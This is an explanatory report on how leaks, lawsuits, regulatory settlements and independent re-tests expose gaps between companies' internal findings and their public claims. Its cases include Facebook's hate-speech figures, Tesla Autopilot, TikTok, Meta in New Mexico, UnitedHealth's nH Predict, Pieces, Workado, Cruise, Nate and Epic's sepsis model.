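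Just Security noted in 2021 that the documents behind the complaints about Facebook were not public and that executives and researchers had framed their figures differently, which made comparison difficult. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab later prepared FBarchive, a searchable archive of the documents, which New America's *Meta's Missteps* described as a way for the public to explore what the press had not covered. In later trials of Meta, Facebook's parent company, lawyers could also question witnesses under oath about internal documents.

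Leaked documents also go out of date. Amnesty International (2025) reported that Meta had lifted some prohibitions on hateful speech and significantly cut back its automated moderation, at first in the United States. Both the rules and the software have changed since 2021, so the leaked estimates do not show how much hate speech Meta removes today.

### Who leaks, and what protects them

Employees are well placed to expose a gap because they can see both the internal finding and the public claim. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger role in exposing fraud than auditors, investors and the SEC, and that financial rewards helped explain why employees came forward.

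Haugen told the UK Parliament that she had repeatedly warned colleagues that critical teams were understaffed. She said that when she later had national-security concerns, she did not know how to escalate them because she no longer trusted her chain of command. She compared this with the situation of a US bus driver, who she said would have a phone number in the break room for reporting a danger to the public.

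She went to the SEC instead, under a program that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The program forbids retaliation against insiders who report wrongdoing at publicly traded companies and pays them an award if their information leads to successful enforcement. By 2020, according to Just Security, whistleblowers' reports had led to $2.7 billion in sanctions and $500 million in awards.

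To use this route, Haugen's lawyers had to present a failure to remove hate speech as a deception of investors. Whistleblower Network News called the theory novel and reported that a second former member of Facebook's integrity team had also filed a disclosure with the SEC. The theory is weaker when the public claim is literally true, as the 97% figure was. Just Security expected the legal risk to depend on whether Facebook's statements were both material and false. The complaints also alleged omissions, which is a better fit for the 97% figure. The SEC would not tell CBS News whether it was investigating.

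California has since passed a law specifically for employees of frontier laboratories. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) imposes reporting duties on developers and forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger or to silence them by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

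Those transparency rules prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who knows that their company's tests found a dangerous capability could therefore report the company for publicly denying it. Norden's slides and Facebook's hate-speech estimates would not have qualified, because inaccurate cancer advice and missed hate speech can do serious harm but do not fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

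The protection is also narrow in whom it covers and whom they may tell. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a bad result in another team's folder may fall outside it and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, who reported much of what the public knows about Watson and Facebook.

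Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. An employee who sues need only show that reporting the problem probably contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover legal fees, but the law offers no award like the SEC's.

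Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates on its investigation. The company must share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

The public will learn much less from these reports than it did from Haugen. SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the authorities from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

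## Evidence from court cases and public records

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, can establish facts such as who had seen a bad result and when, which a leaked slide deck usually doesn't. Lawyers, like leakers, choose documents that support their case, but in court the company can respond with documents of its own. A bigger limitation is that companies settle many cases before trial, and courts often seal the evidence.

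Court records also differ in how much they prove. A complaint contains only allegations. Testimony is evidence, but a jury may disbelieve it. A verdict or a judge's ruling is a finding, though a higher court can overturn it.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla, but the driver must watch the road. In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a car driving itself through the streets near the company's headquarters. According to the caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

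In 2022, lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash questioned Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, under oath about how the company made the video. He said the car had followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and one test car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. He said Tesla wanted to show what it could build, not what customers could buy in 2016.

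The testimony about Tesla's video is strong evidence of a gap by omission. Viewers saw only a successful run, although the people who made the video must have known about the failed ones. The witness worked for Tesla and had no obvious reason to make the company look bad. A jury never decided whether the video was deceptive, because Tesla settled the case in 2024.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been predicting that its cars would reach Level 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere, by the end of 2021. In March of that year, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked CJ Moore, a Tesla Autopilot engineer, about this prediction. According to the department's notes, which outsiders obtained through a public records request, Moore replied that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2, at which a driver must supervise. Tesla's staff explained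 that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement.

Nobody prepared these notes for a lawsuit, so they are more credible than an exhibit chosen by an opponent. But they are an official's paraphrase of a phone call, and they do not show that Moore had told Musk the same thing. Musk was also making a forecast, which can be badly wrong without contradicting any test result. Still, if a company tells a regulator that it cannot vouch for its chief executive's timetable, it has good reason to tell its customers too.

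#### The Benavides trial

Many similar cases against Tesla ended in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025), but one over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, reached a jury. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

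Tesla had said that it did not have the detailed record the car made around the time of the collision, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered the record from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had made a mistake and had not hidden the data on purpose. Whether or not that is true, the episode shows that discovery depends on how well a company searches its own files, and few plaintiffs can afford an expert to check.

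The plaintiffs also challenged Tesla's published safety report, which compares the distance driven per crash on Autopilot with a US average. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, so even accurate crash rates can make Autopilot look safer when it prevents no crashes. In a hypothetical example, every car, with or without Autopilot, has one crash per million miles on highways and four on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of all US miles were on highways, Autopilot would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, less than half the US average of 3.1.

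In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. Most of the award, $200 million, was punitive damages. The rest compensated Angulo ($23.1 million) and Benavides' estate ($19.5 million), according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

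Tesla argued that it should not pay for what a distracted driver did, and that the punitive damages violated Florida law. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected its request to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case then went to a federal appeals court. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to the $42.6 million, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

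The verdict, though large, is weaker evidence of a gap than Elluswamy's testimony. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. To reach that conclusion, it did not need to find that any particular public claim was false or that Tesla had a test result contradicting one.

### TikTok's leakage rates

In October 2024, Kentucky and several other states sued TikTok over harm to children. Kentucky redacted the parts of its complaint that drew on TikTok's confidential documents, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages of material by copying and pasting the hidden text. A judge then sealed the entire complaint at the state's request, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

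The hidden text described TikTok's "leakage", or rule-breaking content that its moderation fails to remove. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reported leakage rates of roughly 36% for content that normalizes pedophilia and 50% for content that glorifies the sexual assault of minors. If TikTok measured these rates against all violating content of each kind, its moderation had a recall of about 64% and 50%, respectively.

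TikTok publishes the percentage of its video removals that happened before any user reported the video. Like Facebook's proactive rate, this measure leaves out whatever the platform misses, so TikTok could truthfully publish 98% even with leakage of 36%.

The complaint also quoted an internal communication that called TikTok's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they "do not account for the content that we miss". This goes further than the leaked estimates of Facebook's recall, which showed that Facebook's staff had an unflattering number, because here someone at TikTok had argued that their own company was engaged in metric substitution. The quotation does not show how senior that person was, or whether the people who published the metrics agreed.

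The rates warrant caution, partly because they come without sample sizes. A rate of 50% could mean one missed video out of two or 500 out of 1,000. OPB notes that the exposed material was mostly summaries of TikTok's studies and messages, so readers had to trust that the state's lawyers had summarized them fairly.

TikTok spokesperson Alex Haurek said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context (Louisville Public Media, 2024). He said TikTok had "robust safeguards" for children and called it highly irresponsible to publish material that a court had sealed. Context could matter a great deal, for example if TikTok had measured leakage only among the videos that were hardest for its software to classify. But the public cannot check Haurek's objection without the full documents, and his statement gave no other leakage rates.

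Material from a similar case in Utah reached the public lawfully. The Utah Department of Commerce's *TikTok Live Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025) describes a December 2023 internal study of TikTok's livestreaming feature, LIVE, which found that minors were more likely than adults to reach the most dangerous kinds of livestream. Views by minors were probably twice as high for rule-breaking streams, such as those with adult nudity, as for other streams. Here too, the state selected the extracts, but they give the study's date and what it compared, which makes them easier for TikTok to rebut.

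### New Mexico's two cases against Meta

New Mexico took Meta to trial twice in 2026, first over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. According to CBS News, jurors in that case considered statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis. They also considered what Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including what it knew about the prevalence of content about teen suicide and about its difficulty keeping out children under 13.

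In March, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Jurors counted violations by user rather than by statement. The judge had told them to work out how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had.

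Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial in this case without a jury and in August published the reasons for his decision, which juries do not normally do. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites Meta's internal findings by date and exhibit number. In June 2019, Meta tested Instagram's recommendations to people who followed minors' accounts and found that Instagram suggested more such accounts. A document from that month reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In August 2022, an internal presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use.

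These are better evidence than the extracts from the TikTok complaints, because Meta's lawyers could cross-examine witnesses about the documents and introduce others. The 2022 presentation was one of Meta's exhibits. Biedscheid also found that Meta's platforms provide a valuable service, that other companies share responsibility for the harm, and that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the litigation. The older findings therefore do not describe Instagram as it was in 2026.

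#### Surveys and prevalence

New Mexico's complaint also challenged Meta's use of prevalence, according to Digital Policy Alert. Facebook had asked the public to judge it by this measure in 2021. Biedscheid found that Meta's published prevalence reports were insufficient to tell the public about the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations, partly because users would struggle to find the reports. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess Meta against its own ability to detect problems and do not show how common the problems are.

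Lubin's criticism applies more to the proactive rate than to prevalence, which Meta designed to capture what its moderators miss. But prevalence is also limited as a measure of children's safety, because it counts only views of content that breaks Meta's own rules, whereas a parent probably wants to know how many children run into something harmful.

In an internal Instagram survey, Meta asked users something closer to the parent's question. About 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days, according to 2023 US Senate testimony by Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who also testified in the New Mexico case.

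A survey result in double digits can coexist with a prevalence far below 1%. Suppose that 0.05% of views on a platform are of harmful posts, spread evenly among users. A teenager who views 500 posts in a week then has a 22% chance of seeing at least one harmful post:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^500 ≈ 0.22

For someone who views 2,000 posts, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post is 63%. If the harmful posts are concentrated among fewer teenagers, fewer will see any, but those who do will see more. Unwanted advances often come in private messages, which a count of post views leaves out. Surveys are also imperfect, since people may misremember or define harm more broadly than the company does. Still, a company that has both survey results and prevalence figures but publishes only prevalence gives parents the less useful measure.

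#### Chatbots and Meta's reply

At trial, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's AI chatbots to create sexualized interactions. Biedscheid wrote that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that users did not treat the chatbots as instructed, though it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools. He ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. He based his chatbot findings on expert testimony and on what Meta should have foreseen, and he did not cite any internal chatbot test that contradicted a public claim.

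Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, mostly by paying for treatment. He also ordered it to report to the state the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material, first within 30 days and then at least annually. Depending on how Meta calculates the rate, it could be close to a recall figure.

According to PBS, Meta's attorneys said at trial that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, while acknowledging that some gets through. Meta promised to appeal the August judgment. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) quoted Meta's statement that it had been "transparent about the challenges" of removing bad actors and harmful content.

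#### The case about Facebook's promises

The second trial, in September 2026, dealt with Facebook's public statements about privacy and content moderation. Jurors found 26 of 29 statements willfully deceptive, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*. Nine of those 26 were about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles.

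In October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported his finding that Facebook continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. The ruling is thus a finding that the company knew, and neither the Watson slides nor the leaked hate-speech estimates could establish such knowledge on their own. In the clearest example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

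The verdict on content moderation is harder to interpret. Hendrix reported that the jury found Facebook had misled the public about its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. But the Associated Press report *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) said jurors found that the state had not proved Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Both accounts could be right if jurors distinguished Facebook's statements about its rules from its claims about how much content it removed. If so, the verdict would support the charge that Facebook misdescribed its policies, for example on special treatment for prominent users, but not the charge that it exaggerated how well its software performed.

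Schuettler also reported that Facebook told the jury it removes 99% of content that violates its standards. Taken literally, that is a claim of 99% recall, far above the low single digits that Facebook's researchers estimated for hate speech in 2021. The figure resembles the proactive rate, which Zuckerberg had once described to Congress as if it were recall. The lawyers may have defined the figure properly in court, and the news report may have shortened what they said.

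Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, and it was expected to appeal. Its lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and argued that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

The jury's method of counting violations lends that argument some support. According to Hendrix, the jury counted 2.1 million violations for each of the 11 statements carried by major news outlets, roughly one for every person in the state. It counted 1,386,648 for each of the other 15, which Facebook made through its own channels. The total of about 43.9 million is therefore a better measure of how widely Facebook's statements may have spread than of how many people they misled. The jury in the child-safety case had to estimate how many teenagers would have acted differently,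 which bears much more directly on whether a gap between internal findings and public claims mattered.

Tesla has raised a similar objection in a lawsuit by buyers of its "self-driving" cars. It told an appeals court that there is no proof that all the buyers saw the disputed claim on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. If courts accept this argument, a company might avoid paying even if it knew its claim was false.

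### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, used software called nH Predict to estimate how much care patients would need after leaving the hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company. They alleged that UnitedHealth relied on the software to cut off care and overrode doctors' decisions, even though the company knew the software had a "90% error rate".

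UnitedHealth has said it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide for care providers and families, and says it bases decisions on the government's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The 90% is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a judge later reversed, so it leaves out every patient who did not appeal. Those patients may differ from the ones who did, since someone with a strong case has more reason to appeal and someone who is very ill may be unable to. The table, which assumes that every appeal was decided correctly, shows how little can be inferred from the figure about denials in general.

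| Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible share of denials that were wrong | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% |

If patients appeal only 1% of denials, a 90% success rate on appeal is compatible with almost any share of wrong denials. Even if that share were known, calculating the software's error rate would require counting the cases in which the insurer approved care, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the software, not an employee, was responsible for each wrong denial. An appeal may also succeed because of medical records that the insurer did not have when it denied care.

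The plaintiffs' figure is therefore also a kind of metric substitution, but it makes the product look worse. A high reversal rate is still a warning sign. An insurer that kept losing appeals would have good reason to review a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed. If UnitedHealth did this, the result would be far more informative than the 90% figure.

The outcome of the case may not depend on the software's error rate. Hilton reports in *Minnesota judge* that Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims of negligence and deceptive insurance practices but let a breach of contract claim continue. The plaintiffs say their policies promised decisions by doctors and clinical staff. If the policies did promise this, the plaintiffs could show a gap between that promise and UnitedHealth's practice even if the software was highly accurate.

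*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out UnitedHealth's objections to handing over many of its records. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota largely sided with the plaintiffs (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She granted their requests, at least in part, for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth then obtained an extension to April 29. Its lawyers said some of the records went back nearly nine years and were difficult to collect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

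Discovery has not yet publicly established how accurate the software is. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add the filed rate doctrine as a defense (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The doctrine limits lawsuits that would in effect change rates a company has filed with a regulator. The court agreed on September 1, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. Those experts may be able to calculate an error rate with a proper denominator, but a settlement or confidentiality order could still keep it from the public.

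## Evidence from official investigations and settlements

Regulators and prosecutors can examine a company's records without waiting for a customer to sue, but they often settle before anyone challenges the evidence in public. After a settlement, what outsiders learn depends on what the company admits and whether anyone publishes the test results.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals have given it their patients' data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output from a generative AI system. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and said the state had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate".

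Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that the state's press release "misrepresents" the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company told HIPAA Journal that it strongly believed its published hallucination rate was accurate. Pieces paid no penalty, although National Law Review noted that Texas law allowed up to $10,000 per violation.

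A settlement like this is weak evidence about who was right. A company might settle because the charge is true or because settling costs less than fighting, and a state might waive a fine because its evidence is thin or because it cares more about what hospitals are told in the future. The announcement did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate or the number of summaries behind Pieces' figure, so outsiders cannot check either side's position.

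They can, however, work out how much testing the claim would need. Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need a sample so large that a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate:

(1 − 0.00001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000

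Any severe error that the reviewers find pushes the number up.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |

At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. This assumes the reviewers would notice every severe error. If they caught only half, they would need to check about 600,000. Finding no severe errors in a sample of 1,000 would rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised figure.

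Pieces had enough summaries to run such a test. It had recently announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million, of which about 54 would contain a severe hallucination at exactly the advertised rate. Pieces could also have counted the errors that doctors reported. That would have taken much less work, but doctors might not notice a false statement in a summary they were relying on.

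The calculation assumes that the rate is per summary, but the state quoted the figure without a unit. If a company counts errors per statement and each summary contains 50 statements, a rate of 1 per 100,000 could mean an error in one of every 2,000 summaries. The company could then test the claim on just 6,000 summaries, if errors occur independently. The rate also depends on which errors count as "severe". Pieces said it had been developing a way to classify hallucinations by risk because the industry had none. The state and the company may therefore have been arguing about different quantities.

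The settlement could resolve this confusion for future buyers. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* explains that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including risks to patients. These terms do not require Pieces to publish the tests behind its old figure.

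### Workado's AI detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. This case also ended in a settlement, but the test results were already public.

According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind the company's AI-text detector for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic and non-academic text and posted the results online. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the academic results, though it sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It ran no tests of its own on such text. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which the FTC says was untrue.

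On a mix of human- and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and its recall, the share of AI-written texts it caught, was only 53.2%. When the FTC announced the case, it said the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent". The agency had reported recall as accuracy, which made the product look worse.

The difference matters to anyone the detector might accuse of cheating. If both figures came from one test with 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written texts, the model would have caught 532 of the AI-written texts and must have cleared 958 of the human-written ones to reach 74.5% overall. It would have wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written texts, whereas a coin toss, to which the complaint compares the detector, would have flagged about half.

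Even with the higher figure, Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was far off. The company had no evidence that its detector was that accurate on the text its customers submitted, which makes this a clear case of an untested claim. It is a poor example of concealment, because anyone who knew which model Workado used could have looked up the results.

In 2025, the FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order, which forbids Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the company must post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Most of the order lasts for 20 years.

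### Cruise

Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, eventually admitted giving a regulator a false report. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

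Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

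According to the report, an engineer told colleagues in a chat channel at 3:45 a.m. on October 3 that the car had moved forward after the collision. At 6:28 a.m., employees received a link to a 45-second video that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees, including some who gave the company's briefings to officials later that day, knew about the dragging before those briefings.

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three meetings that day, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. According to Cruise's employees, the dragging did come up when the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transit officials.

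Cruise told journalists even less, showing them a video that stopped just before its car hit the woman. Its leaders conceded that they never told the media about the dragging. They were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the accident. In the early hours of October 3, executives had asked for shorter clips that showed only the other driver's role. They made those requests before the engineer's message, so the requests are better evidence of that preoccupation than of a plan to hide the dragging.

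Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which counts in the company's favor.

But the firm interviewed none of the regulators, and it could not determine from computer records which video the DMV had seen. It was also working for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

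On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise filed a report with NHTSA that was supposed to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. The report left out the dragging, and so did a follow-up ten days after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

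That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion about intent. Prosecutors may have found evidence that the firm missed or interpreted more favorably to Cruise. Cruise also had a reason to accept the charge regardless of what its employees intended, because prosecutors agreed not to pursue it if the company met certain conditions for three years. It is undisputed that the report omitted the dragging and that many employees knew about it when Cruise filed, but the intent of the people responsible for the report is less certain.

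Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and had to set up a safety compliance program and report on it annually. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million over incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian* (2024). Prosecutors credited Cruise for investigating itself and publishing the findings, which gives other companies some reason to do the same.

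The evidence above concerns only how Cruise described one crash. In November 2023, The Intercept reported that Cruise's internal safety material had identified problems with how its cars dealt with children and large holes in the road. Cruise replied that it treated children as its highest safety priority. Quinn Emanuel's report does not help settle whether Cruise knew of wider weaknesses in its cars, because the firm left the safety of the cars to engineering experts.

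### Nate

Nate was a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. The US government alleges that people did almost all the work. If the government proves its case against the founder, Albert Saniger, it will have shown what the company measured, what he claimed and what he knew.

According to the SEC's complaint (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target users. The SEC alleges that contract workers, many of them in the Philippines, were completing nearly all orders by hand. In June 2021, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

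The two figures are less comparable than they look because the message came 16 months after Saniger's answer. The SEC relies on regular updates from his engineers to show what he knew in 2020. The message is stronger evidence about the funding round that closed in June 2021, but the claims the complaint quotes from that round concern "intelligent automation" and neural networks and include no percentage. Saniger had also qualified his 2020 answer, saying it covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a representative set of users. His lawyers might argue that he was describing how the technology performed when it was used, but the investor had asked about human involvement "today".

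Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called the data a "trade secret". Dated readings from the dashboard, if they exist, would be a better internal record because they would show what the company measured and when. Evidence that Saniger had seen them would make it very hard to claim an honest mistake.

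Before investing, one investor tested the app by having an employee buy something through it, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. A buyer's own trial is a poor test of a product if the vendor knows who is running the trial and can intervene.

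In the fall of 2021, Nate began using bots to complete a significant portion of orders. These were simpler programs than the AI Saniger had described to investors, and they worked only on websites they had been set up for. He had told investors that bots "crash every time the merchant adds a new product". According to the SEC, Nate raised more than $42 million before it closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of it.

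Saniger, who is presumed innocent, pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI* (2025). Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise, described the case in *The First Real Test* (2026) as the first over a company's statements about its AI to head for trial instead of a settlement. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 over their AI claims without admitting or denying its findings. Such settlements leave the limits of the law unclear because no defendant has challenged the government's evidence before a jury. The court in Saniger's criminal case set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and scheduled a status conference for November 5.

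## Evidence from independent re-testing

A hospital that uses a prediction tool can test it on its own patients, and researchers can test any chatbot they can query. Neither needs leaked or court-ordered documents, and the tests produce figures that the vendor did not choose. But these figures contradict the vendor's only if both measure the same thing, which is often the hardest point to establish.

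### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed its first sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by June 2021, when Karandeep Singh's team at the University of Michigan published what it called the first independent validation.

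The team examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold that their own hospital had adopted, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases, a recall of 33%. Its positive predictive value was

843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76–0.83.

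Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not done the tuning a hospital needs before using the model. According to Fierce Healthcare, the threshold was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76.

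Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers cited the same 183 patients, whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, but stressed that they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of these patients. Whether the benefit justifies checking that many alerts depends on how long each check takes and how much the earlier treatment helps, and the study measured neither.

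Epic and Singh's team disagreed more fundamentally about how to define sepsis. Epic had trained the model on patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh told the University of Michigan that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases, which such a model would never learn to find. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

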